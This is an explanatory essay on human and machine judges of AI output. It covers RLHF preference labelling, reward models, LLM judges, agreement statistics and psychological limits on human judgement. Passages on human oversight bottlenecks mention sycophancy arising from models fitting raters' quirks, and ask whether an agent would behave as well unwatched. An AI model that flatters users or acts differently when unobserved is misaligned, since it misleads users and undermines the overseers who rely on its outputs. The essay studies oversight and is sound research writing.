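# Human and machine judges of AI output: where human judgement levels off and whether machines can do better

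## What judges of AI output do and how they are scored

A judge of AI output is a person or machine that scores, ranks or accepts work from an AI system, such as an answer to a medical question, a translation or code. Developers rely on judges when they train and test a model, and users rely on them to decide whether a particular output is fit to use.

For a long time, human experts set the standard. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen (2025) gives the example of a fraud-detection model, which counted as good if it matched professional fraud analysts. That standard stops working once the model outperforms the analysts or its output takes too long to check. Huyen compares developers to a student who has to evaluate the teacher's solution. Machine judges might help, but only if we can tell that they judge better than people do, and the usual ways of scoring judges are poorly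 suited to that.

### Where judgements enter the making of an AI system

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind today's chatbots, first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. This training does not teach it to do what a user asks. The common remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce output that people rate highly. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes how the company turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. People wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. Labellers then compared the model's outputs and marked which they preferred. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a separate model, the reward model, to predict which output a labeller would choose. The reward model then scored new answers, and a training algorithm adjusted the language model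 towards answers with higher scores.

One prompt in OpenAI's post is a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 produced a list of similar requests (explain gravity, explain relativity, explain the big bang), while InstructGPT produced an explanation. A labeller who sees the two answers side by side only has to pick one, which is easy in this case. The prompt, the two answers and the labeller's choice make one training example for a reward model.

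Why ask for a comparison and not a mark out of ten? People use scales inconsistently, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives this as the reason for showing them two outputs at a time. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, connects the picks to scores. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a labeller picks A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

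When a reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts that each has an even chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the predicted chance to about 73%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score wouldn't change the predictions. A reward model can therefore rank the better of two proofs higher without its score showing whether either proof is valid.

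People can also prefer an incorrect answer. In Huyen's example, users ask whether cell phone radiation is linked to brain tumours and choose between the answers "yes" and "no". Their votes would make poor training data. Somebody who asks a maths question because they cannot solve it is also poorly placed to choose between two solutions. Developers still collect such choices. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" and safety evaluation among the tasks it gives to crowd workers.

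Some output needs no judge. For example, a tester can check a program that computes greatest common divisors by running it on 15 and 20 and seeing whether it returns 5. An essay or a summary cannot be checked this way, so a judge grades it, often against a rubric, a written scheme of what earns which score. Increasingly, that judge is an LLM judge, a large language model that developers have prompted or trained to evaluate output, often another model's. It receives the question, the answer and some instructions, and returns a score or a choice, sometimes with reasons. It can grade a book summary in seconds, where a person might first need hours to read the book. But its results depend a good deal on its instructions. Huyen notes that three popular software tools each have a built-in judge for "faithfulness", meaning how well an answer sticks to its source, but one scores from 1 to 5, another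 gives 0 or 1, and the third answers yes or no, so their results are not comparable.

People also review AI output before it is used. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a scheme in which an AI from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne and physicians oversee its work in three stages of review. A mistake by one of these reviewers lets one bad prescription through. Systematic errors by labellers do wider damage, because the reward model learns them and they end up in the answers of the model that developers train with it.

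### Accuracy and agreement

Researchers score judges in two ways. *Accuracy* is how often, or how closely, a judge's verdicts match a criterion, meaning an independent standard of truth such as a known answer or a later outcome. *Agreement* is how often, or how closely, one judge's verdicts match another's, whether or not either is right.

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) complain in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* that the literature often confuses agreement with human labels with accuracy. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, reports an "accuracy" of 92.67% for its LLM judge, meaning the share of verdicts that matched human labels. The annotators had a reference answer, so their labels were probably close to the truth. Annotators of an essay would have no reference answer, so the same figure would measure only agreement.

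The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two judges give the same verdict. This percentage can be misleadingly high when one verdict is very common. Two judges who each accept 95% of answers at random will agree on 90.5% of them on average (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05).

Cohen's kappa takes out this luck. It applies to two judges who sort items into categories:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

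*Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* explains that chance agreement is calculated by multiplying the rates at which the two judges use each category, then adding up the products. Kappa is 0 for the judges who read nothing and 1 for perfect agreement.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On an ordered scale, small disagreements can count for less than large ones. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* lists among its advantages that it works with any number of judges, any type of scale and incomplete data. The same overview gives as a drawback that alpha does not separate systematic bias from random error. A low value could mean that one judge is always harsher than the other, or that both are erratic. A high value does not guarantee that the judges are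 right, since they may share a mistake.

Researchers often compare numerical scores using a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It doesn't measure whether one set is higher overall, so a judge who marks every essay exactly two points too low still has a correlation of 1 with the correct marks.

### A flawless judge and a copy

Suppose Ann and Ben each answer 80% of a long list of yes/no questions correctly. Their errors are independent, so Ben is no more likely to be wrong on the questions Ann gets wrong than on the others. Both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Because each question has only two possible answers, they also give the same answer when both are wrong, so they agree on 64% + 4% = 68% of the questions.

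A machine that is always right agrees with Ann exactly when she is right, which is 80% of the time, and the same is true for Ben. A machine that copies Ann's answers agrees with her 100% of the time and with Ben 68% of the time, and it is right 80% of the time.

| Judge | Agreement with Ann | Agreement with Ben | Average agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person as good as Ann and Ben | 68% | 68% | 68% | 80% |
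| Copy of Ann | 100% | 68% | 84% | 80% |
| Flawless judge | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% |

The copy scores higher on average agreement than the flawless judge, because the flawless judge loses a mark for every human error it avoids. Judges with the same level of agreement can also differ in accuracy. Suppose Ann is right on 80% of questions and a judge agrees with her on 80%. The judge is perfect if they disagree only where Ann is wrong, but its accuracy is 60% if they disagree only where she is right.

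This matters because researchers routinely argue that an LLM judge is fit for use if it agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) defends its graders this way. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) formalises a similar rule, counting a judge as human-like if its average kappa is within one standard deviation of the human average. This seems a reasonable test of whether a judge can stand in for people, but it cannot identify a judge that is better than people, because the copy and the flawless judge both score above the 68% at which people agree with each other.

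Pooling several people's verdicts into one label makes the label more accurate, but it can also make a machine look better than a person when it isn't. If a third person as good as Ann and Ben joins them, again with independent errors, the majority verdict is right on 89.6% of the questions. A machine as good as one person, with errors of its own, will agree with this majority on about 74% of them. This is higher than the 68% agreement between two people only because the majority verdict is more accurate than one person's. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by holding out one person at a time and scoring that person against the pooled verdicts of the rest. A fourth person like Ann, scored against the same majority, would also get about 74%.

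Pooling judgements removes *noise*, the scatter between people or within one person, because it averages out over many judgements. It leaves *shared bias*, an error that most judges make in the same direction. If one question in ten misleads nearly everybody, the majority is wrong on those questions however large the panel. A flawless judge can then agree with the majority on no more than 90% of the questions, while a judge who shares the majority's misconceptions can reach 100%.

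Xu and colleagues show how to use agreement rates to prove that a machine is more accurate than people, given some assumptions about errors. If two people are each right with probability p, and their successes are independent or tend to coincide, they must agree at least p² of the time, so p is at most the square root of their agreement rate. Ann and Ben agree 68% of the time, so the limit for them is √0.68, or about 82%. The machine's accuracy is at least its rate of agreement with the human label, provided that when the label is wrong, the machine is more likely to be right than to repeat the error. If this lower bound exceeds the human upper bound, the machine is more accurate than the average person.

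The flawless judge fails this test against Ann alone, scoring 80% when the bound is 82%. Against the majority of three it scores 89.6% and passes, even under the stricter bound for small panels, which is 88.7% here. The copy of Ann scores 100% against her and passes, although it is no better than she is, because it repeats all her errors and so breaks the proviso. This problem can't be detected from agreement with Ann alone, and there is good reason to suspect it in a model that developers trained on human opinions.

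### How unreliable labels cap a correlation

Noise in human labels also limits the correlation that even a perfect judge can reach. If each human rating is a true value plus unrelated noise, the *reliability* of the ratings, R, is the share of their variance that comes from the true values. Two people with equally noisy ratings will correlate with each other at R, and a judge that gave the true values would correlate with either of them at √R. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) defines this ceiling as the correlation between a perfect predictor and human ratings.

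If "yes" and "no" are equally common among the true answers in the example, Ann's and Ben's answers have a correlation of 0.36, which is also their kappa. The cap is √0.36 = 0.6, and the flawless judge scores exactly that. A reader who saw a correlation of 0.6 reported without the reliability might well think the judge was mediocre.

Averaging more raters raises the cap. The average of k people has a reliability of kR / (1 + (k − 1)R), and *SCRIBE* (2026) states that the cap is the square root of the average's reliability for any number of raters. With five people like Ann, the reliability is 0.74 and the cap is 0.86. With ten, the cap is 0.92.

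The cap applies only if the judge does not share the raters' noise. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) derives a cap of about 0.30 for one very noisy set of ratings but warns that this is not a universal ceiling. The copy of Ann shares her noise, so it correlates with her at 1, far above 0.6. A correlation above the cap may therefore mean that a judge has picked up its raters' errors. Even reliable labels may measure the wrong thing. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, illustrates this with two panels that rated the same summaries. Each panel was internally consistent, but the two panels' ratings were almost uncorrelated.

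### The question in a form that evidence can answer

Statistics on how evaluators disagree cannot show which verdict is correct. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) concludes that this requires a reference independent of every evaluator, and it uses labels from two people who had not seen any automated verdict. Such labels are enough to settle a dispute among machines, but a dispute between machines and people requires a reference that is also independent of the people in the dispute.

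The question for any task is whether there is a human plateau and whether a machine exceeds it by a criterion other than the same human opinion. The *plateau* is the level at which human accuracy stops rising with more experience, effort, information or pay. To establish one, the evidence must show that accuracy stays flat across people with different amounts of at least one of these. The cause may be noise, shared bias or something missing from the material. A single poor average from hurried volunteers is not enough, since they might do better with more time or a reason to try.

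A fair comparison of machine and human judges gives both the same items and the same information, and scores both against the criterion. It also has to specify which people the machine is compared with, because a machine that is right on 85% of the questions above beats Ann and Ben individually but loses to a majority vote of three people like them. Some criteria are stronger than others. An error that the researchers planted, or a diagnosis that later tests confirmed, depends little on the opinions of the people being tested. The judgement of a panel of better-informed experts is a weaker criterion, because the experts may share a bias with everybody else. Some tasks have no criterion yet, and on those a high agreement score doesn't show whether the machine judges better than people.

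## Why human judges stop improving

People's accuracy on a judging task can level off because they draw the wrong conclusions from the material, can't take in everything that matters, or aren't trying very hard. More material doesn't help people who are drawing the wrong conclusions from it. Higher pay may well improve a careless labeller's work, but it probably won't help someone who has misread the case. Much of the evidence comes from psychology experiments unrelated to AI.

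### More information and experience, little more accuracy

In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp published an experiment on how extra information affects judgement. He gave 32 people the case history of a real man, under the pseudonym Joseph Kidd. Eight of the judges were practising clinical psychologists and the rest were students. The history's four parts covered, in turn, a few basic facts, Kidd's childhood, his school and college years, and his time in the army and afterwards. After each part the judges answered the same 25 questions about Kidd's behaviour and attitudes, and stated how confident they were. Each question had five options, so random guessing would score about 20%.

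| Material read so far | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | 26.0% | 33.2% |
| Plus childhood | 23.0% | 39.2% |
| Plus school and college | 28.4% | 46.0% |
| Plus army and later life | 27.8% | 52.8% |

The judges' confidence rose at every stage, but their accuracy hardly changed. By the end, they expected to be right on more than half of the questions but were right on just over a quarter. The clinical psychologists were not reliably more accurate than the students.

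Oskamp used only one case, and scores this close to chance may mean that the case history contained little relevant to the questions. If so, nobody could have become much more accurate by reading it, but the judges had even less reason to become more confident.

Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), argue that confidence often depends on how well the pieces of information fit together rather than on how good they are. A longer life story gives a reader more pieces to fit. Kahneman had experienced this as a young psychologist assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt that he understood each new candidate.

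Later research suggests that Oskamp's result is fairly extreme. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) combined 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians and found a weak positive correlation of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy. The correlation was weakest when clinicians made repeated judgements, as Oskamp's judges did.

Experience helps clinicians about as little as extra pages helped Oskamp's judges. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) pooled 75 studies in which 4,607 clinicians judged matters such as diagnosis, prognosis and treatment. More experienced clinicians were more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen clinician with more experience will be more accurate than one with less about 53% of the time. A later synthesis of research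 from 1997 to 2010, covering 6,685 clinicians, found an effect of 0.16 standard deviations.

These averages come mostly from comparing people who have some training with people who have more. One study in Spengler and colleagues' collection compared people with considerable clinical experience to people with none, and the difference was 1.71 standard deviations, among the largest in the collection. This is only one study, but it fits the idea of a plateau, where people learn a good deal at the start and then very little.

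Physicians may even get worse with experience. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on years in practice and quality of care, concludes that doctors who have practised longer may be at risk of giving lower-quality care. Only 2% of the evaluations it covers found that performance on every outcome rose with years in practice. However, older and younger doctors also trained at different times, so comparing them doesn't show that any individual doctor got worse.

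People can also form an opinion of a model's output before they see any of it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, July 2026) describes an experiment in which 162 people each worked with one of six language models. Each person first read a page introducing the model. A third read a true description, a third read a description of a more capable model, and the rest read a description of a less capable one. Someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5, for example. The participants then used the model to generate an image, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms.

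Before using the model, people who had read an inflated description of it rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for people who had read a deflated one. The gap narrowed over the three tasks but did not close. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people actually used, and the description had no detectable effect on it.

Morabito and colleagues then looked at what predicted the change in people's ratings of the model between the start and end of the session. The quality of the work barely predicted the change. People whose work was one standard deviation better changed their rating of the model's usefulness by −0.01 standard deviations and their rating of its intelligence by 0.11, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Whether the model had met their expectations was a much better predictor, with corresponding figures of 0.47 and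 0.50.

GPT-5 scored the finished work, and its scores correlated only about 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with each other no better. Noise like this would hide part of any link between quality and ratings, but not all of it, because the same scores separated the stronger models from the weaker ones. The participants also believed they knew which model they were using, a cue that labellers comparing two unnamed answers lack unless they recognise a model by its style.

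### How much a judge can take in

In experiments by Irwin Pollack, listeners heard one tone from a familiar set and had to name it. They never confused two or three tones, but they often did with five or more, and with fourteen they made many mistakes. The psychologist George Miller brought this and similar findings together in 1956 and expressed them in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely alternatives, so choosing among n of them takes log₂ n bits, which is 2 bits for four tones and 3.8 for fourteen. As Pollack added tones, the information in the listeners' answers rose to about 2.5 bits and then levelled off. They would have conveyed the same amount by sorting the tones into about six groups without error.

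The limits for other sensations were similar. People conveyed 2.3 bits about loudness, 1.9 about the saltiness of water and 3.25 about the position of a pointer between two marks. The average across all the experiments was 2.6 bits, or between six and seven categories.

In the pointer experiment, some observers could answer with any number from 0 to 100, while others could use only the positions that actually occurred. Both groups conveyed about the same amount of information. By analogy, a judge who marks essays out of 100 may distinguish between them no more finely than a judge who marks them out of ten.

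This limit applies to judging one quality at a time, and essays differ in many ways at once. When tones varied in six respects, including pitch, loudness and duration, listeners conveyed 7.2 bits of information, enough to identify about 150 kinds of tone. But each extra respect added less than it would have conveyed on its own. Judgements of pitch and loudness together conveyed 3.1 bits, well below the 4.8 expected from adding the separate results. Musicians with absolute pitch are also an exception, as they can identify 50 or 60 tones.

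Asking labellers which of two outputs they prefer avoids part of the problem, because they don't have to remember a scale. Each choice conveys at most one bit, but it can reflect a difference too small to show up in marks out of ten.

Attention is a separate limit, and it matters most when a judge is looking for something rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search for tools in cluttered pictures of objects, much as baggage screeners search for weapons. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. This rise in misses as targets become rarer is called the *low-prevalence effect*.

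Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, gives the usual explanation. When targets are rare, people want stronger evidence before they report one, and they give up sooner on a picture that seems empty. They therefore make fewer false alarms but also find fewer targets. Some of the misses may be due to haste, since observers in a later experiment caught many of their own mistakes when allowed to correct their last response.

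Pressing a key too quickly doesn't seem to explain why radiologists miss cancers in hospitals. In the study behind *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, researchers slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of an urban breast screening service over nine months. The radiologists on duty missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half of the patients had cancer, and missed 12%. They knew this was a test, which may explain some of the improvement.

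The effect can be much larger for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players look for illegal items. Players found 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Reviewers of a good AI system's output are in a similar position. As the system improves, serious faults become rarer, and reviewers may well miss a larger share of those that remain. These experiments all used images, so we can only guess how large the effect is for text or code.

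Reading takes time too. At about 240 words a minute, a typical speed for an adult reading non-fiction in English, a reviewer needs seven hours to read 200 answers of 500 words each. If one answer in a thousand has a serious fault, the chance that those 200 include at least one is 18%. If the reviewer also misses 30% of the faults she reads, her chance of catching at least one is 13%. If a model writes 40 words a second, one copy produces text as fast as ten people can read it. More reviewers would help, but their number would have to grow with the output, and these figures don't include the time needed to check whether the answers are true.

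### Effort and pay

Survey researchers use *satisficing* to mean doing just enough. Herbert Simon introduced the term to describe people who settle for an acceptable option instead of looking for the best one, and Jon Krosnick applied it to surveys in 1991. To answer a question well, a person has to work out what it means, search their memory, combine what they find into a judgement and choose the response that fits. People who satisfice do these steps carelessly or skip some. They may take the first reasonable option, agree with any statement they are shown, or give every item the same rating. Krosnick expected more satisficing when the task is hard, the person struggles with such tasks, or they have little reason to care. Paid labelling of AI output can easily meet all three conditions.

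People also fail to check answers even when checking would take seconds. Kahneman and Klein give the well-known example of asking people how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. About half of the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got it wrong, as did up to 90% at less selective universities.

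Paying human judges more may not improve their judgement. In 1999, Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments that varied how much people earned for doing well. Higher pay most often had no effect on average performance, although results usually varied less. It helped on tasks where extra effort leads to better answers, such as recalling items or clerical work, but sometimes worsened performance on problems that were too hard for the participants. Camerer and Hogarth knew of no replicated study in which higher pay alone eliminated people's violations of rationality.

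If pay doesn't affect how well judges perform, that can be a sign of a real plateau. But many labellers earn a fixed sum per task, which gives them a reason to finish quickly and no direct reason to be accurate.

People paid to do small online tasks may now finish fastest by asking a chatbot. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones on two platforms for such work in July and August 2025. They recorded keystrokes and pasted text, and counted a participant as a chatbot user if at least one written answer seemed to come from a chatbot. By this measure, under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk used one. When they asked a group of Prolific workers not to use AI, they detected no chatbot use. On Mechanical Turk, they blocked copying and pasting, which reduced chatbot use but lowered the quality of the data. Each group had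 only about 50 people, and Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a chatbot.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from such workers. More than half had done so to evaluate the output of AI models. Forty-four had seen answers they attributed to a chatbot, and 28 of those mentioned suspiciously fast work as a sign.

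The newest and most direct figures are lower. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a task at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of the submissions. Twenty-one workers, 5% of the group, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

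These numbers are more consistent than they look. Sehgal and colleagues counted submissions of every kind on one of the better platforms, while earlier estimates of 30–40% came from a text-summarising task, which chatbots do easily. The 1% figure may be too low, because most of the workers also used other AI services whose records Sehgal and colleagues didn't have. But everyone in the group used ChatGPT at least weekly, which would push the figure up.

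A rate of 1% is too low for chatbots to explain much of the average error in human labels, but a small labelling project could still hire one of the 21. The assistance went beyond writing. Of the assisted submissions, 53% included a choice, rating or exact answer from ChatGPT, and 55% included a subjective response such as a preference or evaluation. If ratings like these end up in a set of human labels, an LLM judge's agreement with those labels is partly agreement with another machine's output.

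Human judges can perform poorly because they work carelessly, even when human judgement hasn't reached its limit. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a test in which 165 American crowd workers classified texts that other human coders had already classified. Language models agreed with these coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, while the crowd workers agreed with the coders consistently less. The test measured agreement rather than accuracy, but it shows how much a comparison between people and machines can depend on which people take part.

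### When people keep improving

Some people do become very good judges. Experienced nurses in newborn units could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. At first they couldn't tell researchers how they did it, but detailed interviews turned up a set of signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

Klein spent much of his career studying experts like these, while Kahneman was known for showing how often intuition goes wrong. They wrote their 2009 paper to find out where they disagreed, and found that they mostly agreed. In their view, people develop trustworthy intuition if two conditions hold. Their surroundings must be regular enough to contain valid clues to what is going on, and they must get enough practice and good feedback to learn those clues. Chess meets both conditions. So does poker, despite the luck, because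 good bets pay off over many hands.

Kahneman and Klein cite James Shanteau's 1992 review of professions. He found expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and college admissions officers. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor, for example, may be excellent at assessing unpaid bills but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein say such uneven expertise is the rule, so a title or a long career doesn't guarantee good judgement on a particular question.

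Nobody can judge well in an environment that isn't regular enough. Philip Tetlock collected long-term political forecasts for many years and found that experts were no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task rather than the experts, because they think large historical developments are too complex to predict. If they are right, a machine with the same information would reach the same limit, so a plateau in human judgement doesn't always mean that a better judge is possible.

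Feedback can also be prompt but misleading. An early 20th-century physician often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and he checked by feeling the patient's tongue. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so his examinations spread the disease and his predictions came true. Kahneman and Klein use Robin Hogarth's term "wicked" for environments that give such misleading feedback.

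People who label AI output often get no feedback on whether the answer they preferred was right. If their employer scores them on how often they agree with other labellers, they can learn to predict the majority's answer, even when it rests on a shared misconception. Programmers who run the code they have just reviewed get better feedback, at least on faults that show up immediately. On other tasks, training with known answers can supply the missing feedback, but it can't help if the output contains no clues to which answer is right.

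This account becomes circular if we treat experts' success as evidence that their surroundings are regular. Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that regularity isn't always easy to determine, and that it was not obvious in advance that Tetlock's experts would fail. The account is also limited to intuition, and slow checking may succeed where a first impression fails, as the bat-and-ball problem shows.

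### Human feedback as a bottleneck

Five researchers, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, have drawn up a list of what limits human supervision of AI. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), name five bottlenecks:

- judgements that are biased or change with the context
- values that differ from person to person and are contested
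- too little attention to keep up with the volume of output
- weak counterfactual reasoning
- trouble verifying work that calls for more expertise than the supervisor has

The experiments above bear most directly on bias and attention. Verification is difficult because a judge who can't check an answer may have to rely on how persuasive it sounds. Counterfactual reasoning means working out what would have happened in other circumstances, such as whether an AI agent would have behaved as well if nobody had been watching. Contested values are a different sort of problem, because two people who disagree about how blunt an answer should be may both be judging well, and neither training nor averaging will reveal which of them is correct.

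This list does not include motivation as a separate item. That may be reasonable for expert supervisors, but probably less so for the crowd workers who supply many of the labels. Voudouris and colleagues propose the list as a research programme, and argue that developers need ways to amplify human judgement so that it stays reliable when AI systems produce more than people can monitor or work beyond human expertise.

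Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, tries to model the bottleneck mathematically. He treats a person who gives feedback as a communication channel with two stages. In the first, the person forms an internal judgement from what they truly want. In the second, they express that judgement in a visible response, such as a click on the better answer. Each stage can carry only limited information, so the capacity of the whole channel, C, is at most that of the narrower stage. Cao expects this will usually be the first stage.

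Suppose there are M equally likely things that a person might want, and the AI system has to identify the right one from the feedback. In the simplest case, where any mistake costs 1 and a correct choice costs nothing, the average error is at least

1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M,

with C in bits. If there are 1,024 possibilities and the feedback carries 4 bits, the system will be wrong at least half the time (1 − 5/10). To get the error down to 10%, the feedback would have to carry at least 8 bits.

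The formula doesn't include the number of training examples, so Cao concludes that more labels alone can't push the error below this floor. He adds that once a model trained hard on such feedback has used up the real information, it will begin to fit the raters' quirks. This could help explain *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. The explanation is plausible, but Cao argues from theory and doesn't test it on a model.

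The conclusion about labels depends heavily on Cao's assumptions that each example has its own target, independent of the others, and that the system gets one response about it. If ten people judge the same item independently, their responses can together carry up to ten times as much information about it as one response, which is why pooling removes noise. Developers also hope that a million labels reflect roughly the same underlying wishes. If so, information about those wishes may accumulate across labels, which the theorem doesn't account for. More labels would still not correct a bias that the labellers share if nothing in their responses reveals it.

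Cao doesn't measure C for any real labelling task, but he lists this among the priorities for future work. Measuring it will be harder than measuring the capacity of Pollack's listeners, because Pollack knew which tone he had played and could compare it with each answer. To do the same for a labeller, a researcher would need to know what people truly want from an AI system without relying on their feedback.

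## Clinicians outscored by a formula that copied them

A machine that reproduces every verdict of a human judge, like the copy of Ann, is exactly as accurate as the judge, but one that reproduces only the judge's general habits can be more accurate. Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) showed this with clinical psychologists and a formula simple enough to work out by hand.

### Goldberg's experiment

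The data came from Paul Meehl, who had asked 29 clinical psychologists to judge 861 psychiatric patients using only their scores on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. The patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, which had diagnosed each as either psychotic (out of touch with reality) or neurotic (suffering from anxiety, for example, but in touch with reality). The psychologists placed each patient's profile of scores on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

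Goldberg then fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings:

rating = w₁ × (score 1) + w₂ × (score 2) + … + w₁₁ × (score 11) + a constant.

Goldberg chose the weights by regression, which brings the formula's results as close as possible to the psychologist's ratings. If a psychologist tended to rate people with high paranoia scores as more psychotic, paranoia got a positive weight. Goldberg used the real diagnoses only afterwards, to see how well the psychologists' ratings and the formulas' ratings correlated with them.

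| | Psychologists | Formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Of the 29 formulas, 25 were more accurate than the psychologist each was modelled on. When Goldberg fitted each formula to a tenth of the patients' profiles and tested it on the remaining patients, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist in 72% of the comparisons.

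The formulas' average lead was small, though, and varied between hospitals. In one group of 200 patients, all 29 formulas beat the psychologists they copied. Goldberg marks three other groups, totalling 300 patients, as "uncontaminated", which normally means that the people who made the diagnosis had not seen the test. The formulas did better on average in two of these groups, but the psychologists did better in the largest, and they come out slightly ahead when the groups are weighted by size. Goldberg's experiment shows that a formula can outscore the psychologist it copies, but other studies are needed to establish how often this happens.

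Douwe Yntema and Warren Torgerson reported the effect before Goldberg, in 1961. They studied people who had learned to judge shapes that varied in size, form and colour. One person's judgements correlated 0.84 with the right answers, and a formula fitted to those judgements reached 0.89, even though the researchers had defined the right answers by a rule that simple addition could not fully reproduce. Psychologists now call this method of fitting a formula to a person's judgements *judgemental bootstrapping*.

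### Why the formula does better

Goldberg's explanation is that a clinician "has his days". People get tired, bored or ill, and may rate the same profile differently on Monday and Friday. These fluctuations have nothing to do with the patient, so they can only make the ratings less accurate. A formula avoids this source of error because it always gives the same profile the same rating.

The *lens model equation* makes this precise. It takes its name from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who pictured people as seeing the world through a lens of imperfect clues, or cues. In Goldberg's experiment the cues are the test scores. The equation splits a judge's accuracy, r, into two parts:

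r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

- r is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the truth.
- Re is the correlation between the truth and the best possible weighted sum of the cues. It is low if the cues contain little information that a sum can use.
- Rs is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the formula fitted to them. It is low if the judge is inconsistent.
- G is the correlation between the judge's formula and the best possible formula. It is 1 if the judge weights the cues perfectly.
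- C is the correlation between the parts of the truth and of the ratings that the two formulas fail to explain. It is positive if the judge uses valid information that a weighted sum misses, such as a telling combination of scores.

The accuracy of the judge's formula is G·Re. The formula applies the judge's weights without error, so Rs and C both drop out.

A judge with G = 0.9, Re = 0.6, Rs = 0.7 and C = 0 has an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.38, while her formula's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If she also notices things the formula leaves out, so that C = 0.4, her accuracy rises by 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.71 = 0.23 to 0.61, while the formula's stays at 0.54. The two are equally accurate when C is about 0.28.

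In Goldberg's data the averages were G = 0.68, Re = 0.46, Rs = 0.77 and C = 0.08. Inconsistency lowered the typical psychologist's accuracy by about 0.07, and information outside the formula raised it by a little under 0.05. To match the formula, the psychologists would have needed a C of about 0.13. Meehl had picked this task because clinicians believed the MMPI had to be read as a pattern and that adding up scores would miss what mattered. The psychologists did pick up something that the sum missed, but not enough to make up for their inconsistency.

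A low Rs doesn't always mean a judge is erratic. A judge who consistently follows a complicated rule will also be hard to predict from a weighted sum. The formula then removes part of her rule along with any noise, and C shows whether that part made her judgements more accurate.

### Errors that survive copying

If a psychologist gives too much weight to a misleading score, the formula will do the same for every patient. Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser warned in 1965 that a model fitted to several judges will reproduce any misconception they share.

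A simple calculation shows how much averaging can achieve. Suppose that several people estimate the same number, with a shared bias b and independent noise of standard deviation σ. Then

expected squared error of one judge = b² + σ²

expected squared error of the average of n judges = b² + σ²/n.

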